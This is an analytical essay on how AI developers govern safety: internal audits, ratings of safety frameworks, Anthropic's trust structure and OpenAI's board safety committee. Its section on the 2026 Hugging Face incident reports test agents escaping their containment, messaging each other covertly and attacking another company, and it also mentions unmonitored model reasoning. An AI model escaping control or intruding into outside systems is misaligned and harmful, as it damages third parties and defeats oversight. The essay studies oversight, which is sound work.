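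Schuett also concedes that audits annoy busy researchers and can delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its methods, which might have added weeks or months. He argues that a delay can also benefit the developer, since Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example is weaker than it looks because investors were reacting to a public error, whereas a hidden biological danger might not affect the share price for years.

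Senior managers can also find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors. Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI, so Schuett suggests that developers train some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing. Even good auditors would lack an established method because the industry has not agreed on good practice, so an auditor reviewing a test for deception, for example, may first have to argue for a standard.

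Schuett does not think developers should decide for themselves whether to have internal auditors. European banking rules already require banks to have them, and he expects AI developers will eventually need regulation, which may include the same requirement. In other industries, the law often sets the principle and regulators fill in the details through guidance, which they can change more easily than the law as methods improve.

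### Four choices in setting up the unit

Gomez and colleagues take up the practical questions that Schuett left open, starting with what the auditors should examine. They distinguish three levels.

| Level | What auditors examine | How fast findings go out of date | What this level alone can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities are accurate and filters block harmful answers | Fast, because people keep finding new ways around filters | Theft of the model |
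| Systems | Access controls, security, monitoring and the response to incidents | More slowly | How dangerous the model is, and whether the company should have released it |
| Governance | Who decides, what they know and who can overrule them | Slowest | Whether the filters and security work |

Governance audits cost the least and disrupt engineers the least, so a company that wanted credit for being audited might choose to do only these. The credit-reporting company Equifax could have passed such an audit a month before hackers exploited known weaknesses in its software in 2017. It had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it had not fixed those weaknesses. Auditing at all three levels costs the most, but a check at one level can catch a failure that another misses.

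The next choice is whether employees or an outside firm should do the audit work. Employees know the company and can read secret material without taking it outside, but outsiders may suspect them of going easy on their own company. Staff who move from the safety team also need a cooling-off period before they audit controls they helped to design. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it may not understand the technology. It also has a conflict of interest if it sells the company advice. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

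Gomez and colleagues consider a mixture the most flexible option, with an employee heading the unit and bringing in specialists. They point to METR's review of a report by Anthropic on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic supplied written answers, interviews and responses to a detailed checklist, and METR rated the strength of the evidence mostly without inspecting the underlying sensitive material. This protected Anthropic's secrets, but a reviewer who relies on a company's answers can miss what the company overlooked or chose to leave out.

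Companies usually audit their riskiest activities once a year. That is slow for AI. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a developer might release three more before its next audit. Quarterly audits would keep up better but take staff away from safety work. A rapid review of a single problem takes six to eight weeks and supports weaker conclusions. Software can check some controls continuously, such as whether the company keeps complete logs, but someone then has to audit the software.

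Gomez and colleagues recommend revisiting the audit plan several times a year, because updating it costs much less than doing more audits. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. Three months later it disclosed a state-sponsored campaign that AI had mostly carried out. An audit plan written that summer would have ranked this risk too low by autumn.

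The hardest choice may be how much auditors can see. Organisation charts and policies are fairly safe to share, but they show only what the company intends. Internal procedures show whether a control is well designed. Interviews and incident records show whether people follow it. To judge the model itself, auditors need test results, system logs and sometimes the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and a thief could use them to run the model without any safeguards.

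Developers can share even this material. Auditors can work in a "clean room", on computers with no outside connection and no way to copy files, while the company records what they do. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, limited access to two models' private written reasoning for a fixed period. If the company still refuses, professional standards let auditors give only "limited assurance" instead of "reasonable assurance", and the auditors should explain what they could not check. Directors should treat "limited assurance" as a warning, since the company may have withheld the evidence the auditors most needed.

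### One release decision, from plan to board report

Suppose the developer with the worrying pathogen test launched its model on Monday after all, because its leaders decided the filters were good enough. Gomez and colleagues describe the stages of an audit and the evidence auditors should test. An audit of the launch decision, with some invented details, might go as follows.

The head of internal audit scores the company's main risks for likelihood and impact. In Gomez and colleagues' sample list, theft of a model's weights and help with biological or similar weapons each score 15, while misuse of an unreleased model by the company's own staff scores 8. The auditors then trace how the harm could happen and list the points where the company could prevent it, each of which they could audit: the test that reveals the ability, the filter, the decision to release, the monitoring of users and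 the response to an incident. They propose to start with release decisions, and the board's risk committee approves the plan.

The auditors first assess the design of the company's procedure by reading its safety framework and internal rules. They check who may approve a release, what evidence that person needs, and when directors must be told about a bad result. If the rules promise directors only "regular updates", the auditors can already report that there is no deadline for telling them.

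They then check what people did. For Monday's launch and the three before it, they compare the raw test results with the summary the leaders received. They compare digital fingerprints of the files to check that the company released the same version of the model it tested. They read the unedited minutes and interview staff to learn whether anyone objected and what happened next. They also ask for a case where the framework stopped or changed a launch. If the company can't name one, its models may all have been safe, or it may have a framework that doesn't constrain launches.

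In this case, the raw results show that the model gave usable help in 30 of 100 attempts. Engineers tightened the filter and ran the test again, and the number fell to 6, which is the figure the leaders saw. But the engineers had used the same 100 requests to adjust the filter. The second test therefore showed how well the filter handled requests it had been built to catch, and nobody knew how it would handle new ones. The auditors write this up in the form that Gomez and colleagues suggest:

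| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rating | High |
| Finding | Engineers adjusted the filter on the requests that the safety team then used to test it |
| Impact | The leaders approved the launch without knowing how often the filter fails |
| Recommendation | Repeat the test with new requests, and keep test requests from the engineers in future |
| Management's response | Agreed; new test within ten days |
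| Person responsible | Head of safety testing |

The head of internal audit presents the report to the committee, and managers leave the room for part of the discussion. The directors, not the auditors, judge whether the launch was right. They could ask management to restrict the model until the new results arrive, or order it to do so if the committee's charter allows. After the next launch, the auditors check whether the safety team kept its test requests secret.

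The sample plan allows 100 days of work for an audit of tests for dangerous abilities, which three auditors could finish in about seven weeks. The model would have been in public use throughout, so the audit would mainly improve the next launch, unless the directors had asked for it early enough to cover this one.

An auditor would also have trouble finding this fault without the raw requests, which are dangerous because they describe how to grow a pathogen. If the company had shown the auditors only the summaries, they would have reported that the safety team found a problem, fixed it and tested again, as the procedure required.

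### What twelve developers promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* shows how far developers' published promises were from this design. In it, SaferAI researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company's response. A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework never mentions the subject, 50% if it covers it moderately well, and 100% if nothing is missing. Firm promises score higher than statements about what a company "may" do.

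The median score for governance was 20%. Anthropic scored highest at 49%, followed by G42, an Emirati company, at 38% and OpenAI at 35%. Cohere scored lowest at 7%, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also scored below the median. The table shows the items most closely related to board committees and the three lines model.

| What the researchers looked for | Highest score | Other scores above 10% | Companies at 10% or below |
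|---|---|---|---|
| A board committee that oversees risk | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic, 25% | 9 |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Anthropic and G42, 25% | 9, of which 7 scored zero |
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Cohere, G42 and Microsoft, 25% | 8, all at zero |
| A risk committee of senior managers | G42, 90% | Meta, 25% | 10, of which 9 scored zero |

A company can score highly with very little text. Naver, a South Korean internet company, received its 90% largely because its framework gives the final decision on risks to the board or a risk management committee. Microsoft received its 50% for stating that its framework falls under the company's usual governance, "including independent internal audit". The researchers could not tell whether Microsoft's auditors would examine how well the company controls AI risks or only whether staff followed the procedure.

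Anthropic's first place is also weak evidence about its board. Its framework had no designated board risk committee, though the directors approved changes to the policy and received reports on models' abilities and safeguards. Anthropic gained points for other measures, such as letting employees report breaches anonymously and promising to share information with the government. It also had a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approved relevant decisions to train or release models. The researchers were unsure whether this officer belonged to the first line or the second. An officer who approves a launch helps make the decision, so they can't also give the directors an independent view of it.

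Companies did best on describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. So in most cases a reader could learn who makes the decision, but little about who, if anyone, checks it.

A company that matched the best of the twelve on every governance item would have scored 75%. The researchers suggest that governance is lagging because companies haven't adopted practices that already exist, whereas nobody may yet know what good practice is in analyzing AI risks. This seems right for committees and auditors. Banks have had both for decades, which suggests that AI developers don't need years of research before they can have them.

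The scores depend on judgment. One researcher made the first assessment of governance and two others checked it, but all three worked for SaferAI, which had developed the criteria. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which then came second for governance. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check them, but SaferAI's help still gave G42 an advantage.

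### Promises and conduct

The study scored only what companies had written in their AI frameworks. It did not examine whether they kept their promises or had good controls that the frameworks left out. xAI, for example, had committed in its framework to share test results, but it released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on the model's abilities and risks. Amazon and Meta scored zero for internal audit because their frameworks gave internal auditors no part in checking AI risks, yet as listed companies they must have audit committees that oversee their controls over financial reporting.

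A study of frameworks can miss oversight that a company describes elsewhere. Microsoft scored 10% or less for board oversight, but its 2024 transparency report on responsible AI said that the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee provides oversight of its policies in this area. That committee could be quite active, but an outsider can't tell from the word "oversight" whether the directors see a model's test results before its release.

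Companies' ratings can differ depending on the evidence used. SaferAI gave Meta 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which covers a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Meta had made more specific promises about analysing threats and monitoring released models, but other ratings also count factors such as published safety research. An investor or regulator who relied on only one rating could misjudge both companies.

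Frameworks also change faster than reviewers can rate them. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that could review its decisions. Version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The company may have kept all three councils, but outsiders no longer know which group to ask about.

xAI weakened its text more plainly. In February 2025 it promised to have outsiders test its safeguards. By August it was saying only that it "may" show unedited versions of its publications to outside testers or government agencies, and it had dropped the promise that outsiders would test the safeguards themselves.

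Anthropic's 49% is also out of date, because it applies to a version from May 2025. In February 2026 the company adopted a third version, which removed its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. Unlike xAI, Anthropic published a long explanation, which makes the change easier to judge. However, directors who oppose a launch can no longer rely on the old commitment.

Anthropic took much the same position when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it, but would take other steps to slow frontier development only if the whole industry did. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, also thought the filing played down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Companies write these filings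 to inform investors and avoid lawsuits, so the tone may be a poor guide to what Anthropic would do, but the filing is much better evidence of who has legal control.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the SEC on October 26, describes five classes of shares. Two exist only to give particular people control and carry no right to profits.

| Class | Who holds it | What the holder votes on |
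|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of the directors |
| F (a single share) | A company that the seven founders own | General matters, including the election of the other directors, with 50.1% of all votes |
| A | Public investors and other shareholders | General matters, with one vote per share |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
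| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

The Trust is meant to be independent, with trustees who have no financial stake in the company. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Trust has five trustees when full and can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders' votes decide who fills the other three seats.

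The arrangement protects most of Anthropic's directors from the founders better than Facebook's privacy order protects that company's committee. Anthropic's founders cannot vote for the Trust's four directors, while Facebook's committee members still depend on Mark Zuckerberg's votes for re-election to the board. The Trust's four directors would ordinarily have enough board votes to create a safety committee or appoint its members.

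The Trust also partly addresses the problem of independent directors whose own shares would gain from a quick launch. Trustees without a stake have no such reason to favour speed when they choose directors. But the directors they choose may still own shares, and those directors would vote on a delay.

Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. That might happen just when the Trust was needed most, since many employees own shares and would lose money if the company held back a model. Overruling the Trust would still require broad agreement inside the company, so one executive who wanted to launch a model could not do it alone.

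The Trust also depends heavily on who the trustees are. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which might have preserved the company's mission or made the Trust less independent.

Anthropic says it expects the Trust to focus mainly on extreme events and other long-range issues. For example, the Trust could make sure that the company's leaders have reasons to test models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first. In practice, the Trust's choices have leaned towards people who have run large institutions. Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, had joined as a trustee. According to Anthropic, directors appointed by the Trust became a majority of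 the board when Vas Narasimhan, who has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, joined.

Mowshowitz may be too harsh in thinking that the Trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. Someone who has decided whether a drug is safe enough to sell has faced a question similar to the one in the pathogen example, and Bernanke knows how banks fail. But neither background would help much in judging whether a filter test was sound.

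The only board committee Anthropic must have as a listed company is an audit committee, whose required work covers the company's accounts but not its AI models. Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some governance requirements but not this one. Trading began on November 19, 2026, so under the usual timetable a majority of the committee's members must be independent by about February 2027 and all of them by about November 2027.

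Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, chairs its board, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is also a director. A worried director could find it awkward to ask the president to put her own launch plan on the agenda. A board can reduce this difficulty by giving an independent director the right to add agenda items and call meetings.

The power to choose directors gives only indirect control over a launch. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether to release a model. Before release, they shared that decision and the safeguards report with the board and the Trust. This gave both bodies a chance to object, which is more than most developers promised, but the framework gave neither a veto. Frazier reviewed the arrangements described in the prospectus and did not think he had seen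 any explicit requirement that release decisions go to the board. If the executives went ahead with Monday's launch over the Trust's objections, the Trust's surest response would be to replace directors, and the new directors could then replace the chief executive. By then, the public would probably have been using the model for weeks.

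## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a board committee that can halt the release of a model. Agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware have required OpenAI to keep the committee since October 2025. No other leading AI developer appears to have a similar obligation. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that it formally asked for delays twice. But it remains unclear whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs before OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

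### From a voluntary committee to a required one

When OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024, its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, who was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. Altman left the committee in September 2024, when the board made it independent. Its members were then Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI said that management would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases and that the committee could delay a release.

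OpenAI also had an internal safety board that reviewed new models. Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer, said under oath that Altman, the chief executive, once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip this review, and that he was not telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, 2026). This is one person's account, given in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer. Directors are harder to bypass because they don't work for the chief executive, but they too may have to rely on management to tell them which models need their attention.

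The committee became mandatory because OpenAI needed two state attorneys general not to oppose its restructuring. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In 2024 it proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. Attorneys general supervise charities, so they could have challenged this in court. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed the plan after pressure from Delaware's Kathy Jennings and California's Rob Bonta. Jennings then required a list of commitments in exchange for not objecting. Bonta's office, which had investigated for a year and a half, called its terms "concessions" in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization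 Plan* (2025).

The most detailed terms for the committee are in a memorandum of understanding between the California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI, dated October 27, 2025. Delaware's terms are nearly the same. The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and "the company" below means the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC.

### What the California memorandum requires

Paragraph 8 requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The same limit applies to everything the committee's members do in that role. In the earlier pathogen example, waiting for better filters would cost the developer $100 million, while launching would cost outsiders an expected $1 billion. An ordinary company's directors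 might launch to avoid the $100 million cost. OpenAI's directors could not count that cost as a loss to shareholders, and would have to weigh the harm to everyone else.

Directors could still argue for a launch. OpenAI needs revenue to pay for its research, including safety research, so a director could claim that an expensive delay also harms the mission. A director could also claim that a less careful rival will launch first if OpenAI waits. The memorandum rules out neither argument, and a court would find it hard to tell a sincere argument from an excuse. The mission's breadth makes this harder. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, points out that the leading AI companies all claim to benefit humanity but have reached very different views about what that permits.

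Paragraph 9 keeps the committee inside the Foundation and gives it oversight of safety and security in "model development and deployment". Because the Foundation and the company are separate legal entities, they must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over what the company does in this area. The right must be consistent with practice before the restructuring, but outsiders can't tell how much that guarantees because they don't know that practice in any detail.

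Under paragraph 11, the committee can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Managers therefore can't override the committee by loosening a threshold or by pointing out that a model has passed its tests. But the paragraph does not expressly mention halting a training run or an internal experiment. The committee could probably order such a halt as one of its "mitigation measures", since paragraph 9 covers development, but managers could cite the omission to resist the order.

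The Foundation must also notify the attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority. Paragraph 11 sets no minimum period for this notice, while a separate paragraph requires 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change in the company's control or mission. The Foundation does not need the attorney general's consent, so an attorney general who thought the change broke the agreement would have to challenge it.

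Paragraph 10 bars the committee's chair from the company's board but lets the chair attend all meetings of that board and its committees. The chair receives whatever information the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are sent about safety. This is better access than most outside directors have, but it depends on what managers send to the company's board. If managers tell neither board about an incident, they haven't broken this paragraph, and nothing else in the memorandum sets a deadline for reporting incidents to the committee.

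Paragraph 13 entitles the Foundation to the company's research, models and employees, free of charge, where it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two sides disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could use this right to look for problems itself, for example by having a company researcher rerun a test or read the raw results. But the researcher would still have a manager at the company and might hesitate to contradict that manager's report.

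When the parties signed the memorandum, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Paragraph 14 gave the Foundation a year to have at least one more director who served only on the Foundation's board. A director on both boards approves the company's plans in one role and judges them on behalf of humanity in the other. The memorandum requires these directors to take annual training on the difference between the two roles.

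Paragraph 16 requires the company to have an Audit & Risk Committee made up solely of independent directors. The company's board itself decides whether a director has a tie that could compromise their judgment. The memorandum does not specify the committee's tasks, its powers or what information it must receive, though its name suggests the combined audit and risk committees found at other companies. Nor does the memorandum divide risks between this committee and the Safety and Security Committee. The theft of a model, for instance, would be both a security failure and a financial loss, and directors at other companies have worried that when a risk falls under two committees, each will leave it to the other.

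### Who can enforce the agreements

California's attorney general can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the attorney general's written consent. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues that either official could in principle intervene if the committee let OpenAI release a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

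The Foundation could also sue the company to enforce the contract on the approval right, but that is unlikely while nearly the same people direct both. Members of the public have no obvious way to enforce the agreements. In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations concluded from evidence in Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI was abandoning its mission. The coalition wrote to Bonta asking him to revisit the deal (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026).

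The memorandum sets no fines, unlike California's SB 53. An attorney general would also have to discover a breach before acting on it. To help with detection, members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the California attorney general's office twice a year, and senior managers every quarter. The memorandum does not provide for regular meetings with the Safety and Security Committee, although its members should know the most about whether managers are cooperating.

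A written consent that the board signed on September 15, 2024 defines the committee's powers. The contract between the Foundation and the company should show which actions need the committee's approval, and a support agreement covers staff and resources. None of these documents was public in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The attorney general must receive the approval contract and any material amendments, so at least one authority outside OpenAI should be able to read it.

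### The two delays

On May 12, 2026, Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. He said the committee had also caused delays many other times by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

This is probably the best public evidence that a board committee at an AI developer has changed decisions. Kolter was under oath, and OpenAI would have records that could contradict him. But Not For Private Gain notes that the public lacks details about when and why the committee used its powers. A two-day wait for a missing test result and a two-month wait for better safeguards would both count as delays. The lack of resistance is also hard to interpret. Managers may respect the committee, or it may have asked only for delays that were easy to accept.

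The dates of the two formal requests would be especially useful, because the committee could already delay releases in September 2024, more than a year before the agreements. If both requests came before October 2025, they show that a voluntary committee can affect launches, but not what the legal obligation added. If they came afterwards, the obligation may have made the committee bolder or managers more willing to listen.

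### Who knew about the Hugging Face incident

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well unreleased models could carry out cyberattacks. The models worked as agents, pursuing tasks without a person directing each step, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They got out of it and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The table follows Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on OpenAI's technical report, employees' public statements and press reports.

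| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who is known to have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| From May 12 | Agents that should have been working separately exchanged messages | An OpenAI team saw the messages in May but did not understand their significance |
| June 27 | Suspicious activity continued | OpenAI's incident responders linked it to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required" |
| July 4 | Agents crashed an internal server | Staff, who repaired it |
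| July 7 | OpenAI resumed the tests | The staff involved |
| A weekend in mid-July | About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face, but not OpenAI |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the attack, which it had also reported to the police | The public; OpenAI then worked out that its own models were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public |

Employees, not directors, seem to have decided to continue the tests in June and resume them in July. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes or involved it in these decisions. OpenAI has since said the committee will oversee its investigation.

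If managers told the committee in June, its members had the authority to demand safeguards and may have failed to use it. If managers did not, the committee's powers were of no use in the most serious safety failure OpenAI has disclosed. It seems quite plausible that managers did not tell the committee. The models had not been released, so a committee that mainly reviews models before launch would have had no occasion to discuss them. The staff who saw the warnings also did not think them serious enough to stop the tests, let alone call the directors.

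The committee might still have found part of the problem by asking routine questions. OpenAI has acknowledged that the software it uses to monitor models' reasoning was not running on these tests. A director who had asked in April which experiments ran without monitoring could have learned about the gap without understanding how the agents might exploit it.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* stresses that nobody instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also got into other organizations' systems without permission, so the failure may be due more to how the industry tests models than to OpenAI's board. That makes it harder to blame the committee, but a committee with explicit oversight of model development might have been expected to ask about these tests.

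### Decisions after the attack

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that on August 18 OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of this kind and said it would rewrite its safety rules. OpenAI restarted the run ten days later. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, was the first to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised in the framework to make an update before any model reached that level, but Not For Private Gain found that it had not yet done so. OpenAI's public statements do not make clear whether the committee required the pause or approved the restart.

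The reorganization of the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, looks more like a management decision. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in other teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the report and added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said that the team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The critics' *OpenAI Report Card* puts the change just before the Hugging Face incident, which conflicts with both the Financial Times' date and OpenAI's denial.

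Both sides agree that separate leaders now handle separate risks. The committee therefore needs to know who can explain how those risks fit together. If only Jain can, the directors depend heavily on one executive and would benefit from hearing from the separate leaders too.

On September 9, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee. He used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and is an unusually critical appointee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of permanently losing control of AI at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but warned that these figures were subjective. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable. He also wrote that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee does not yet meet this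 standard because its record is secret.

Christiano's appointment, about six weeks before the deadline, gave the committee a second AI researcher and the Foundation a second director who is not on the company's board. The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that this met the requirement. Delaware's version calls for two such directors. California's refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair, which, read strictly, might mean that someone already on the board in 2025 had to give up their company seat. Neither attorney general appears to have pressed that point.

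Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Reuters reported that Jain said the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Since Jain is an executive, management may have made the decision alone, but the committee could have insisted on it or made clear that it would refuse approval. The case is therefore weak evidence for either side. If management acted alone, a voluntary control worked at considerable cost to the company, whereas if the committee forced the decision, this would be its most important known intervention.

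### The dismissed employees' letter

In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before wrote to the committee, the executive Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on it.

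Rumors had linked the three to a leak to the press. They denied it and said they had tried to follow the company's rules, which were still changing during the investigation. Wang also described opening an executive's sensitive email by accident and reporting it within minutes. The letter gives only their side, and an employer can have good reasons for dismissing someone but be unable to discuss them publicly. The three do not say which executives made the decision or whether the committee knew about it in advance.

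Even if the dismissals were justified, the committee has reason to care about their effect. Its members work part-time and rely on employees to notice problems. If researchers now think that talking frankly to outsiders or directors could get them fired, the committee will hear less from them. Balesni wrote that he had coordinated some of his work with board members, so at least one informal channel to the directors existed. The committee could protect such channels by meeting safety staff regularly without managers present and by reviewing any dismissal of an employee who had recently raised a safety concern, though the memorandum requires neither.

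The letter also asked OpenAI to keep Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. This would give the committee a source of information outside management. But it depends on a voluntary promise, and the researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to reduce that access.

### California's subpoenas and lawsuit

Bonta investigated the Hugging Face incident and sent OpenAI subpoenas. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It did tell Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued the Foundation and the company.

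California Attorney General Bonta's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Bonta wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has found. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

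The complaint is based on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Bonta did not need the 2025 memorandum to bring such a case, and could have brought one against a developer with no safety committee. The complaint also treats the Foundation and the company together as "OpenAI", so its claim that OpenAI ignored or missed warnings does not show which warnings reached a director.

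The dispute over the subpoenas suggests that the memorandum's regular meetings did not give the attorney general enough information. The memorandum requires OpenAI to provide "timely information about its operations" before those meetings, but according to the state, investigators lacked basic details about the other incidents months after the attack. Facebook's privacy order addressed this problem by requiring an outside assessor to gather evidence independently. The memorandum lets Bonta hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review certain major transactions, not safety.

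### Staff, overlapping boards and disclosure

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help oversee the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires in March, mostly for grantmaking and general operations, and still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about staff for safety research, not replying directly to the criticism. Most safety researchers can reasonably stay at the company, where the models are, but the committee also needs a few people whose careers do not depend on the managers they are checking.

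The Foundation's stake in the company was worth close to $200 billion. Five experts at $1 million a year each would cost it one forty-thousandth of that each year, so it could hire them without relying on paragraph 13.

Christiano's arrival left nine of the Foundation's eleven directors on both boards. Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain notes that two directors appointed in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, D'Angelo held shares in the chip maker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreements. Safety decisions that delay releases could reduce how many chips OpenAI needs. These ties don't show that anyone voted improperly, but they make it more important to know how the board decides who is independent. OpenAI has not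 published the details of its conflict of interest policy.

Critics have also questioned which written rules the committee is supposed to enforce. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with SB 53 and the European code. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework, partly because it mostly covers models released to the public. OpenAI (2026) had said when introducing the new framework that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and the new framework also describes the two as working together. The second framework can be weaker without replacing the first, because a company can keep a demanding internal policy while making narrower promises in the document that exposes it to fines. But the Preparedness Framework dated from April 2025 and still did not mention the committee's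 power to halt a release that the thresholds allow.

OpenAI has added some controls since the attack. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document their safety arguments before continuing any advanced training run of the kind OpenAI had paused. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The written safety arguments could be especially useful to the committee because directors could examine them while a model is still in training. However, OpenAI called its proposals early guidelines and can revise them without asking the attorneys general.

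OpenAI's first annual report on its mission would be a natural place to answer these criticisms. Paragraph 17 of the memorandum requires a public report at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published it by September. Not For Private Gain asked that the report cover when the committee had delayed models, how the committee learned of the Hugging Face incident and what staff it had. The memorandum requires only that the report "demonstrate its progress toward its mission", so OpenAI could comply without covering any of this. The group also found no public confirmation that the Audit & Risk Committee existed or of who sat on it.

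### Whether the committee's rights would survive a listing

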